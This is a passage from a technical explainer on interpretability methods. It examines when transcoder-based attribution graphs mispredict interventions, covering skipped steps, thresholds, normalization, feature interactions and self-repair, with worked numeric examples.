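Their difference is the derivative of the transcoder's error, which is the term that a local replacement model leaves out. Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared size of this difference to the training loss:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2$$

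Here the penalty is 6, one for each wrong entry off the diagonal, even though the reconstruction error is zero.

Olah gives a more general reason to compare layers by their Jacobians instead of their weights, which is that many sets of weights describe the same layer. For example, a layer computes the same function if we reorder its neurons, or if we double a ReLU neuron's input weights and halve its output weights. The Jacobian of a ReLU layer stays the same under both changes because it is a sum, over the active neurons, of products of input and output weights.

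Computing full Jacobians during training would be very expensive, but there is a cheaper estimate. If $M$ is the difference between the Jacobians and $v$ is a random vector whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, then

$$\mathbb{E}_v \|Mv\|^2 = \|M\|_F^2$$

Each training step therefore only has to compare how the two layers respond to a tiny change in one random direction.

In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the datapoint feature, although the ordinary features for the first three inputs stayed slightly rotated. Olah points out that a transcoder might get a spurious match by learning features with large weights and very negative biases, which would contribute large slopes while barely active. He also notes that a perfect match may be undesirable in a real model, because the Jacobian can include side effects of sharing neurons. If a model spreads one feature over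 ten neurons that also help to represent other things, the Jacobian should have one large component for the feature and nine small ones that are such side effects.

Slopes also describe only small changes, but ablating a feature or reversing its sign can be a large change. Olah presents the note as very preliminary and asks readers to treat it like a colleague's informal remarks at a lab meeting. The note makes a strong case that unfaithful transcoders are possible, but we can't infer how common they are in language models from a one-layer toy model with artificially repeated data.

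### Copenhagen and Denmark

The prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the 18-layer model completes with "Denmark", may provide an example from a real model. Ameisen and colleagues found that the per-layer graph has a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features. In the CLT graph, these collapse into features in layer 1.

The collapse can be convenient. In many models, including this one, the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a signal has to be amplified repeatedly or it becomes small relative to what later layers add. A CLT can represent all this amplification with one feature. The resulting path is shorter, which makes it easier to read and less likely to have a gap that stops the analyst from tracing it back.

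But in the per-layer graph, some Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, which starts a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this chain. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the CLT is unfaithful here to the extent that the original model also has the chain.

An invented example shows how a CLT can match the model on the prompt but diverge from it after an intervention. Suppose the model's Copenhagen and Denmark signals both have strength 1 after an early layer, and each of the next three layers adds half of each signal to the other. Both signals grow to 1.5, then 2.25, then 3.375. A CLT can produce the same values with early features that write fixed amounts of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.125 to both signals at those three layers. Suppose the analyst then removes the Denmark signal just after the early layer.

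| Final strength | Copenhagen | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention, both accounts | 3.375 | 3.375 |
| Denmark removed, signals reinforce each other | 1.75 | 1.625 |
| Denmark removed, early features write both signals | 3.375 | 2.375 |

If the signals reinforce each other, Copenhagen loses almost half its strength. If the early features write everything, it loses nothing.

To tell the two accounts apart in the original model, an analyst could remove the Denmark direction after an early layer, keep attention frozen, let the later MLPs run, and measure how much those MLPs write in the Copenhagen direction. Measuring the activation of a later Copenhagen feature would be less conclusive, because if the feature's encoder vector overlaps with the Denmark direction, its activation would change even if no MLP responded. Ablating the Copenhagen features would also help little, because both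 accounts predict that Denmark will weaken.

Ameisen and colleagues don't report this experiment with the example, so it remains a plausible case of unfaithfulness and not a demonstrated one.

### Why the training objective rewards skipped steps

*Circuit Tracing* mentions this risk, but *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that common sparsity penalties encourage it. In a Boolean toy model whose true steps are known, the paper shows that a CLT can replace a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits with the same behaviour.

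We can see the incentive in a smaller example. Suppose a model has three inputs that are each 0 or 1, and computes

$$B = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad C = \text{ReLU}(B + x_3 - 1)$$

in its first and second layers. $B$ is 1 when the first two inputs are both 1, and $C$ is 1 when all three are. A faithful CLT has one feature for each step, so two features are active when all the inputs are 1. But a CLT could instead use two features that both read at the first layer:

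$$G = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2), \qquad H = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - 1)$$

$G$ writes to both $B$ and $C$, and $H$ writes only to $B$. The transcoder reproduces $B$ and $C$ exactly on all eight inputs, with at most one feature active on each.

The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues used favours the shortcut. Up to a constant factor, each feature adds $\tanh(c \cdot \|W\| \cdot a)$ to the penalty, where $a$ is the feature's activation, $c$ is a constant and $W$ is the concatenation of the feature's decoder vectors. When all three inputs are 1, the faithful CLT's penalty is $2\tanh(c)$. $G$ has two decoder vectors of length 1, so its $\|W\|$ is $\sqrt{2}$ and the shortcut's penalty is $\tanh(\sqrt{2}\,c)$. This is between 50% and 71% of the faithful CLT's penalty, depending on $c$. On the other inputs, the two penalties are equal.

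Setting $B$ to zero after the first layer changes $C$ from 1 to 0 in the original model. In the shortcut CLT, $C$ stays at 1 because $G$ reads the inputs and writes directly to $C$. The graph has no path from $B$ to $C$, so it wrongly predicts no effect.

A standard ablation of $G$ would not reveal this. With constrained patching over the first layer, ablating $G$ removes $B$, and the original second layer then lowers $C$. The graph's edge from $G$ to $C$ predicts the same fall, so a correct prediction about $G$ doesn't show that the step through $B$ is absent.

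Olah argues that transcoders can't diverge too far from the original model because each must predict the model's true state after a single nonlinear step. Two sorting algorithms would likewise have to be similar if their memory had to match after every operation. This argument is stronger for per-layer transcoders than for CLTs, because CLTs can compute a later layer's output from an earlier layer's input. In the example, a per-layer transcoder could also ignore $B$, since the three inputs are still in the residual stream, but this wouldn't save any features.

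The evidence from real language models is weaker. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports preliminary cases in which per-layer and cross-layer transcoders suggest sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. At least one explanation must be wrong or incomplete, but not necessarily the CLT's, because the model might use a direct lookup and the per-layer transcoder might add steps that don't exist. The two types predicted the direction of perturbation effects about equally well, so the CLT's shortcuts don't seem to make it much worse on average.

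Better scores on indirect measures won't settle such disagreements. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that claims to explain a network's computation require intervening on a feature and measuring how the behaviour changes. They cite work in which sparse autoencoders whose feature directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

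### Addition by rotation or by lookup table

How models represent numbers is a more contested case. Lindsey and colleagues observed that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, because they are trained to preserve information but not geometry, and gave addition as an example. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that language models represent numbers in a helix-like shape and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead show lookup-table features, such as one that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers that end in 5.

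To find the last digit of a sum, the trigonometric method places the ten digits around a circle, 36 degrees apart. The digit 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324 degrees. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, the same direction as 180 degrees, which is the position of 5. A lookup table gets the same answer using a separate entry for each of the 55 pairs of digits, ignoring order.

Ameisen and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary. Kantamneni and Tegmark started from the model's representations and found small subspaces that track a number's size and its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Keeping only these subspaces preserved much of the model's performance. In Ameisen and colleagues' view, the CLT features show high-precision and low-precision versions of the same method. Some features track the last digit, and others track the approximate size of the sum. Some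 important features also respond to the operands much like neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark described with periodic functions.

Neither the transcoder features nor the helix account seems to describe the computation completely. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their features may not be the simplest way to divide it up, and that some of the less important, roughly periodic features may be artifacts of a periodic representation. But the graphs also contain important features for numbers that start with 9 or 95, which periodic functions can't describe. The team considers this consistent with some error in the helix account, which is itself an approximation.

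Olah distinguishes faithfulness from simplicity. Many separate features can approximate a continuous shape accurately, which makes the graph harder to understand than it needs to be, but its predictions can still be right. The lookup table is unfaithful only if it responds differently from the model when someone changes the input.

An analyst could test which method the model uses by rotating the 6 in 6 + 9 by 18 degrees, halfway to 7, and leaving the 9 alone. The trigonometric method then gives an answer at 198 degrees, halfway between 5 and 6. A lookup table gives the same angle if its features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 9 are both half active, because their outputs sum to that direction. But if the features have sharp thresholds, the answer may stay at 5 and then jump to 6 as the rotation increases. The ablations on "36+59" are less informative because removing a final digit should disrupt the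 calculation under either method.

Part of the disagreement may also come from studying one prompt at a time. Lindsey and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces", which can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not directly how it computes $x + y$ in general. Researchers usually find structures such as the helix by comparing many prompts.

Goodfire's study of GPT-2 raises the same issue. For the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to continue with a number above 11. One CLT feature was active only for years ending close to 11, and it promoted larger numbers and suppressed smaller ones. An earlier study without transcoders gave a somewhat different account, with less emphasis on such narrow cases. Lindsey and colleagues think the narrowness probably results from how sparsity shapes transcoders, and that comparing graphs over many years could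 reveal a more general circuit.

### Replacing features with linear transforms

Training the replacement model to imitate the original's final outputs, which Lindsey and colleagues tried without improving the replacement score, doesn't determine the mechanism. Another option is to change what a sparse unit can compute. An ordinary transcoder feature reads one direction and writes one direction, so a transcoder with $k$ active features has the Jacobian

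$$J_{\text{TC}} = \sum_{i \text{ active}} d_i\, e_i^\top$$

where $e_i$ and $d_i$ are the encoder and decoder vectors of feature $i$. The rank of this matrix is at most $k$, meaning that the output can respond to changes in at most $k$ independent directions. Sparsity therefore limits how many of the original layer's slopes a transcoder can match, no matter how well someone trains it.

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, explore a different kind of replacement layer, in which each sparse unit is a linear transform instead of a single feature. They describe the method as still in development and many of their results as incomplete. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) introduced a closely related design, Mixture of Decoders, which expands a layer into tens of thousands of specialised sublayers. Each sublayer applies a full-rank linear transformation,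 and only a few are active on any input.

Olah's toy model shows why this might help. On $p$, all three relevant inputs are positive, so a single transform that copies its input gives the right outputs. It also has the right slopes, as long as small changes to the input don't affect how active the transform is. The layer gets the sparsity that made the datapoint feature attractive without the false connections between inputs. But other combinations of signs need other transforms, and there are eight combinations for three nonzero inputs and 1,024 for ten. Each transform is also a whole matrix, which may be harder to interpret than one feature's pair of vectors.

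Mixture of Decoders achieved a significantly better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders in language models of up to 3 billion parameters. "Faithful" in the paper's title means that the method reconstructs the original layer's outputs without greatly increasing the model's next-token loss, not that it responds correctly to interventions.

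## Thresholds, normalization and interactions between features

A graph can mispredict an intervention even if its transcoder responds to every input exactly as the original MLP does. The edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation on the prompt, but the feature's response to a large change also depends on things the edges leave out, such as the point at which it switches off.

### Crossing a threshold

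In the earlier example, feature A contributes 3 to feature B, B contributes 2 to feature C, and C contributes its whole activation of 3 to the logit. Ablating A lowers C's pre-activation to 1.5, so the linear reading predicts that the logit will lose 1.5. But if C has a threshold of 2, a pre-activation of 1.5 is too low to keep it on, and the logit loses C's whole contribution of 3.

The error depends on how strongly the analyst steers A. If A has $m$ times its normal activation, the linear reading gives C a pre-activation of $1.5 + 1.5m$, and C switches off once $m$ falls below one third.

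| Steering factor for A | Loss predicted by the linear reading | Loss with C's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| −1 | 3 | 3 |
| −2 | 4.5 | 3 |

At a steering factor of −1, the linear prediction happens to be right because, like the real model, it puts C at zero. An analyst who tried only this factor, which Ameisen and colleagues often use, would see no disagreement in this example, even though the same graph's prediction for a simple ablation is off by half.

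Perturbing the local replacement model would predict the loss of 3, because that model applies the thresholds. An analyst can also see the risk without running anything, since C is only 1 above its threshold and A supplies 1.5 of C's input through B. The analyst would need to look up C's threshold in the transcoder's parameters, because the edge weights don't include it.

The original model's MLP computes the signal with many neurons rather than with such a switch. Their combined response may decline gradually where the transcoder's response drops from 2 to 0. The original logit might then fall by 2.2, which is more than the linear reading predicts but less than the replacement model predicts.

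### Inputs that only work together

Suppose a feature receives 2 from each of two inputs and has a threshold of 3. Its activation is 4, and the graph attributes 2 to each input. But removing either input leaves 2, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls from 4 to 0.

Write $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ for the losses from removing each input alone, and $\Delta_{12}$ for the loss from removing both. The interaction between the inputs is

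$$I_{12} = \Delta_{12} - \Delta_1 - \Delta_2$$

The interaction between two features is the effect of ablating both minus the effects of ablating each alone. It is zero when the effects add up, but here it is $4 - 4 - 4 = -4$. Dividing the credit differently between the edges wouldn't help. If each edge had a weight of 4, the graph would predict both single ablations correctly, but the weights would sum to 8 for a feature with an activation of 4.

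Addition gives a model a reason to need features like this. A feature that reads two numbers directly has a pre-activation $h$ made up of one part for each number, so

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

If the feature exceeds its threshold for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also exceed it for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so no single feature of this kind can detect that a sum is 5. Ameisen and colleagues use this argument to explain the lookup-table features in their addition graphs. A feature for 6 + 9 activates only when both digits are present, so it has the same structure as the example, and its threshold makes it useful.

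Their interventions on "36+59" would not have exposed an error of this kind. They reversed the sign of the features for a digit, which in the example changes an input of 2 to −2. The linear reading then predicts an activation of 0, and the threshold also sets the activation to 0. Setting the input to zero would have exposed the error, because the linear reading predicts an activation of 2 when the feature is actually off.

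### Suppressed features that switch on

An ordinary attribution graph has no nodes for inactive features, so it leaves out any feature that another feature keeps inactive. Removing the suppressing feature can activate the suppressed one, whose downstream effects are missing from the graph.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a circuit of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answers "Basketball" when a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologises and names no sport when asked about Michael Batkin, because it has no record of him.

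In the graph for the Batkin prompt, sports features push the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. Features that are active on chat prompts in general switch this group on, so the model declines to answer by default. "Unknown name" features strengthen the group further. On the Jordan prompt, the "can't answer" features were inactive or less active. The researchers traced the inputs to these features and found that "known entity" and "known answer" features were inhibiting them.

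A graph built only from the features active in the "Basketball" answer would leave out any "can't answer" feature that was fully suppressed. An analyst can add an inactive feature by hand, but has to know which of tens of millions to add. Comparing the two prompts solved this, because a feature that matters on one and is inactive on the other is a good candidate.

The interventions mostly supported the circuit. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" and "known entity" features on the Batkin prompt, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Inhibiting the "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt did not make the model decline to answer, and the interventions generally had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

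A threshold could explain part of this. The numbers below are invented inputs to one "can't answer" feature, which is active whenever their sum is above zero.

| Prompt and intervention | Default | Unknown name | Known entity | Sum | Active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| Jordan | 3 | 0 | −6 | −3 | No |
| Jordan, "unknown name" added | 3 | 2 | −6 | −1 | No |
| Jordan, "known entity" halved | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | No |
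| Jordan, "known entity" removed | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Yes |

Adding the "unknown name" input does nothing because the suppression is stronger than it needs to be to keep the feature off. But in this example, completely removing the "known entity" input is enough to switch the feature on. When an intervention works only at several times the normal activity, that suggests something else is missing, and Lindsey and colleagues take the high intervention strengths as a sign that they have captured only part of the mechanism.

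"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also examines a mistake that Haiku makes without any intervention. When a user asks for a paper by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model names a famous deep learning paper that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly. When the researchers inhibited them substantially, the "can't answer" features became more active, and eventually the model declined to answer. The wrong answer therefore seems to have resulted from suppression of the "can't answer" features, which an analyst who looked only at the features promoting the paper's title would miss.

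Finding suppressed features without a second prompt is harder. Ameisen and colleagues suggest ablating features and looking for inactive ones that are only "one ablation away" from being active. The feature in the table meets this condition on the Jordan prompt, because removing one input raises its sum from −3 to 3. If two separate groups each contributed −6, removing either would only raise the sum to −3, and the search would miss the feature.

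Studying the transcoder's weights across many prompts doesn't solve the problem either. Many of these weights connect features that never influence each other on real text, so analysts filter them by how often both features are active together. If one feature always succeeds in suppressing another, the two are never active together, so the filter removes the connection between them.

### Normalization denominators that change

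The remaining frozen quantity is the normalization denominator. Suppose the residual stream has two components, 3 and 4. The length of this vector is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, so after normalization the components are 0.6 and 0.8. (Many models divide by the root mean square instead, which differs from the length only by a constant factor.)

If an ablation removes the first component, the length falls to 4 and the second component becomes 1.0 after normalization. Every later feature that reads the second component then receives 25% more input from it, although the intervention didn't directly change that component. In the frozen copy, the denominator is still 5, so the second component stays at 0.8, and the graph has no edge for this effect.

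Large steering factors cause a different error.

| Steering factor for the first component | Recomputed denominator | Frozen denominator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| 0 | 0, 1.0 | 0, 0.8 |
| −1 | −0.6, 0.8 | −0.6, 0.8 |
| −5 | −0.97, 0.26 | −3.0, 0.8 |

In the original model, the normalized vector always has a length of 1, so a component can't go below −1 however strong the steering is. In the frozen copy, the component grows in proportion to the steering factor. At a factor of −5, the copy overstates the steered component by about three times and doesn't reproduce the two-thirds drop in the other component. At −1 the frozen copy is exact, because reversing a component doesn't change the vector's length.

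These numbers exaggerate the effect of ablating one feature, which usually accounts for much less of the residual stream. If a component makes up a fraction $f$ of the squared length and is at right angles to the rest, steering it by a factor $m$ multiplies everything else by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + f\,(m^2 - 1)}}$$

In the example, $f$ is 0.36. For a component with $f = 0.01$, ablation strengthens the rest by only 0.5%, but steering by −5 weakens the rest by 10%. Frozen denominators are therefore a minor problem for most single ablations and a more serious one when an analyst multiplies a whole supernode by a large factor.

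Some models may use the normalization denominator to discard old information. Ameisen and colleagues cite a conjecture by Heimersheim and Turner that the residual stream grows from layer to layer for this purpose. A layer can write a larger vector in another direction, which increases the denominator and shrinks everything older, instead of writing the negative of the earlier information. Ablating the features that wrote the large vector would strengthen the older signals again, but a graph with frozen denominators can't predict this because it has no negative edges to represent the suppression.

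The denominators may also have caused the large errors in magnitude that built up over many layers when Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both models. Suppose a perturbation makes the residual stream 20% longer without changing its direction. In the original model the denominator also grows by 20%, so the next MLP receives the same input as before. In the frozen copy the next layer's features receive 20% more input, so they write more, and the layer after that again receives a vector that is too long. The error would be mostly in length, which fits the finding that the direction of the change deteriorated only gradually.

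Ameisen and colleagues only suspect this. It can't be the whole explanation, because the magnitude errors were worse for larger dictionaries, and the local replacement model freezes its denominators regardless of dictionary size. Freezing the denominators in both models, as they did with attention, would show how much of the magnitude error disappears.

### Gradient methods that failed for similar reasons

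Researchers found related problems in earlier, faster substitutes for activation patching. Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for each component, which makes it too slow to test every component. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

Attribution patching instead estimates every effect from one gradient calculation. If a component has activity $n$ on the prompt and $n'$ on the prompt that supplies the patch, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the model's behaviour, the estimate is

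$$\hat{I} = (n' - n)^\top\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together. In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two common reasons why it misses important components.

Saturation can make a gradient-based estimate miss a real effect. Suppose an output equals $\min(z, 1)$, and patching lowers $z$ from 5 to 0. The output falls from 1 to 0, but the gradient at $z = 5$ is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero. In transformers, this often happens in the attention softmax. Kramár and colleagues corrected the estimate by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model.

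The other problem is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9.5 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.5. If the estimate of the indirect effect is only 5% too large, the estimated total is 0.025, one-twentieth of the true value. GradDrop repeats the calculation with the gradient through one layer set to zero each time, then averages the absolute values of the results. This prevents most cancellations but requires one backward pass per layer.

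Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed the flat regions with integrated gradients, an older technique that averages the gradient along a path between two inputs. On the path from $z = 0$ to $z = 5$, the slope of $\min(z, 1)$ is 1 for the first fifth and 0 afterwards, so the average slope is 0.2. Multiplying this by the change of 5 gives the correct effect of 1. Hanna et al. approximated the average with five steps and tested the method on six tasks in GPT-2 small. The resulting circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as circuits from plain gradients, although circuits from full activation patching were sometimes better than both.

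Attribution graphs avoid part of the saturation problem. Transcoder features replace the MLP's nonlinearity, so an edge between two active features is an exact linear contribution rather than an estimate from a local slope. The softmax doesn't cause poor gradients either, but only because the graph omits changes in attention. The region below a feature's threshold is still flat. A suppressed feature doesn't respond to small changes in its inputs, so a gradient-based method would assign it zero attribution, and the graph omits it for the same reason.

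Cancellation applies more directly to attribution graphs. If two paths between a pair of nodes contribute 10 and −9.5, their total is only 0.5, so a small difference between the transcoder and the original MLP on one path can change the predicted total by many times its size or reverse its sign. Indirect influence avoids this only by ignoring signs, as GradDrop does.

In the threshold example, integrated gradients would give a worse estimate than the graph's linear prediction. As the analyst lowers A from its normal activity to zero, C's contribution to the logit falls smoothly from 3 to 2 and then jumps to 0. The integrated gradient includes the smooth part but misses the jump, so the estimated loss is 1, while the true loss is 3 and the graph's prediction was 1.5. With JumpReLU features, running the model forward with the perturbation applied is safer than averaging gradients.

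### How far measured effects are from adding up

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that feature effects are often close to additive when researchers remove features that are active on a prompt, but much less additive when they combine steering vectors. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) selected the 16 most active autoencoder features at one layer and token of each prompt. They removed different subsets of these features, usually 384 subsets per prompt, and recorded how the model's behaviour changed. They then fitted a sum of individual feature effects to some of these results and tested it on the others.

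Their main score is the share of the variation between subsets that such a sum can't explain. For the two inputs of 2 with a threshold of 3, the feature's activation is 4 if both inputs are present and 0 for the other three subsets, which gives a variance of 3. The best additive fit explains 2 of this, so the score is one third. With a threshold of 1, the activations would be 4, 2, 2 and 0, which a sum fits exactly, so the score would be zero.

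The median score was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, but many scores were small. The median for subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B was about 0.02. In the 18 main settings, a sum of individual effects ranked unseen subsets almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.978. Adding a term for every pair of features raised the average correlation to 0.996 and improved the ranking in every setting.

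Ma and colleagues combined 16 published steering directions in Llama-3.1 8B and measured the effect on 1,400 exam questions. Summing the individual effects left 64% of the variation unexplained. Adding pairwise terms reduced this to 39%, which means that much of the interaction involved three or more directions at once.

These scores limit how well a linear reading of an attribution graph's edges can predict interventions. Such a reading is an additive prediction, and apart from estimation error, no additive prediction can explain more of the variation than the best additive fit. An actual graph could do much worse, since its edge weights come from the transcoder rather than from a fit to intervention results. However, the features here came from sparse autoencoders, not transcoders, and the scores don't separate the contributions of MLPs, attention and normalization.

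The size of the intervention probably accounts for some of the difference between removal and steering. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derived a formula for how a component interacts with the parts of the model that bypass it. The same algebra applies to two changes $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ to the residual stream. If the rest of the model is a smooth function, then up to a sign convention

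$$I_{12} = \delta_1^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_2$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the average matrix of second derivatives, a measure of how curved the function is over the range of the changes. If the function is linear, the interaction is zero. If the curvature stays about the same, halving both changes cuts the interaction to a quarter, while the separate effects fall only to about half. This agrees with a control experiment by Ma and colleagues, in which removing only half of each feature's contribution lowered the unexplained share in eight of nine settings.

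Vaidvanathan and colleagues also measured interactions between attention heads in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must work out who received an object. They replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from a prompt with different names. Replacing the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the model's preference for the right name by 4.75, and replacing the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. If these effects were additive, replacing all 144 would lower it by about 6.2, but the measured drop was 3.68, less than for the circuit alone. The other heads therefore raise the preference for the right name when the circuit is intact and lower it when the circuit's outputs have been replaced, so a fixed contribution can't describe their effect in both cases.

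Some of the pairs in that circuit resemble the two inputs that only work together. Some of the seven groups of heads that take part in the task pass on information about where a name is repeated, which later heads need. All 36 pairs of such heads had a negative interaction, meaning each head mattered less once the other was removed. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) measured the same quantity for pairs of components in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found it was not negligible.

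The choice of outcome measure can also create an interaction. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that in some layers, ablating the two strongest French features together raised the model's loss on French text by significantly more than the sum of their separate effects. On Spanish and Japanese text, the effects were roughly additive. Loss is a nonlinear function of the logits, which can produce this pattern, though the French features may well depend on each other.

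Suppose the right word's logit is 4 above that of its only competitor, and each of two ablations lowers this lead by 3. Together they lower it by 6, so their effects on the logits add exactly. The loss, $\log(1 + e^{-\text{lead}})$, rises by 0.30 after either ablation and by 2.11 after both, which is more than three times the sum of the separate increases. An attribution graph's edges lead to logits, so an analyst who compares its predictions with changes in loss could find an interaction even though the graph predicted every logit correctly.

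## Redundant pathways and compensation

When two inputs only work together, ablating one of them does more than the graph predicts. With redundancy, ablation does less, so the output hardly changes even when the ablated feature has strong paths to it. Other active paths may already carry the same information, or components that were quiet on the prompt may respond to the ablation and offset it, which is called self-repair.

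### A backup feature that switches on

In the running example, C contributes 3 to the logit, and ablating A should lower that contribution by 1.5. Suppose the model also has a backup feature D, which receives 2 from other inputs and −3 from A. D's pre-activation is −1, so it is inactive on the prompt and has no node in the graph.

Ablating A removes the −3, so D's activation rises to 2. With a weight of 0.6 to the logit, D adds 1.2. B and C still fall exactly as the graph predicts, but the logit falls by only $1.5 - 1.2 = 0.3$.

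D crosses its threshold the same way the suppressed "can't answer" features do in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Those features led to a different answer, but D promotes the answer that A was already supporting.

| Steering factor for A | Lost through B and C | Added by D | Net change in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.3 | −0.45 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| −1 | 2 | 3 | +1 |

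Removing a third of A's activity lowers the logit more than removing all of it, and reversing A raises the logit. If an effect shrinks and then changes sign as the steering gets stronger, an analyst has good reason to look for something like D.

Running the ablation in the local replacement model would also reveal D if the transcoder has learned a feature for it. It wouldn't reveal a backup attention head that takes over by attending to a different word, because attention patterns are fixed in that model.

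### Parallel paths

Suppose instead that two features, P and Q, are both active on the prompt and each sends a signal of 3 to the same MLP. The MLP's response levels off, so it adds 3 to the logit whether it receives one signal or both. Ablating either feature alone doesn't change the logit, but ablating both lowers it by 3.

| Ablation | Backup example | Parallel paths |
|---|---|---|
| A, or P | −0.3 | 0 |
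| D, or Q | 0 | 0 |
| Both | −1.5 | −3 |

In both columns, the joint ablation has a much larger effect than the single ones, so it can't distinguish a backup from a parallel path. An analyst can tell them apart by recording the features' activations. Ablating P doesn't change the activation of Q, the parallel path, while ablating A raises the activation of D, the backup, from 0 to 2. Q also has a node in the original graph, so an analyst can find it without running an experiment.

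Ablating one of two parallel paths can still reveal its contribution. In the Michael Jordan example, ablating either path to "basketball" changed the logit greatly, as expected if their contributions add. The single ablations in the table fail to reveal each path's contribution only because the MLP's response levels off.

An unchanged answer can also be consistent with the graph. If two paths each add 3 to the right answer's logit, and that logit is 4 higher than the next candidate's, removing one path still leaves a lead of 1. The model therefore gives the same answer, as a careful reader of the graph would have predicted.

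### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found a two-step route in its graph. Features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to activate features that promote "Austin". They concluded that the model also uses "shortcut" reasoning that skips Texas. The Gemma-2 2B graph in the joint review by Lindsey and colleagues also contains both routes.

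Lindsey and colleagues tested the Haiku graph by setting groups of features to negative multiples of their normal values. They chose and labelled the groups before measuring any effects. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, ran similar experiments on Gemma. All of these results concern features.

| Model | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
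| Haiku | Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" barely changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Haiku | Inhibit "capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, and "Texas" barely changes |
| Haiku | Inhibit "Texas" and activate "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |
| Gemma | Inhibit "Texas" | The model answers "Albany", the capital of New York |
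| Gemma | Inhibit "capital" | The model answers "Texas" |
| Gemma | Activate "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

These results fit the two-step route well. When the Texas step changes, the model still names a capital, but it is the capital of another state. Lin calls the Gemma results fairly strong evidence but not proof.

The inhibition experiments provide much less evidence about the direct shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" than about the route through "Texas". Inhibiting "Dallas" weakens both routes at once, and a negative steering factor can make a redundant route look necessary. Suppose the Texas route adds 4 to the "Austin" logit, the shortcut adds 2, and the best alternative has a logit of 1. Setting the Texas route to zero leaves "Austin" at 2, so the answer doesn't change. Reversing the Texas route gives $-4 + 2 = -2$, so the answer changes even though the shortcut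 alone would have been enough to keep it.

An analyst could measure the shortcut by ablating "Dallas" while holding the "Texas" features at their normal values. Any remaining drop in the "Austin" logit (2 in this example) must come from routes that bypass those features. Setting the "Texas" features to exactly zero would then show whether the shortcut is enough on its own.

Lindsey and colleagues also swapped in features for places other than US states, and these swaps needed larger injections to change the answer. Every swap had to overcome the same shortcut, so the shortcut doesn't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that the non-state features may fit less naturally into the circuit active on the original prompt.

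### Self-repair in attention heads

Most of the evidence that quiet components respond to an ablation comes from attention heads. In 2022, Wang and colleagues described the 26-head circuit that GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) summarises this circuit as having three primary "name mover" heads and eight backup name movers, which mainly take over after the primary ones are ablated. The effect of ablating the primary heads therefore understates their contribution in the intact model.

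*The Hydra Effect* (2023), from DeepMind, reports similar behaviour in whole layers. When the researchers ablated one layer of attention heads, a later layer appeared to take over its function. They distinguish this from ordinary redundancy and describe the model's computations as "actively self-repairing".

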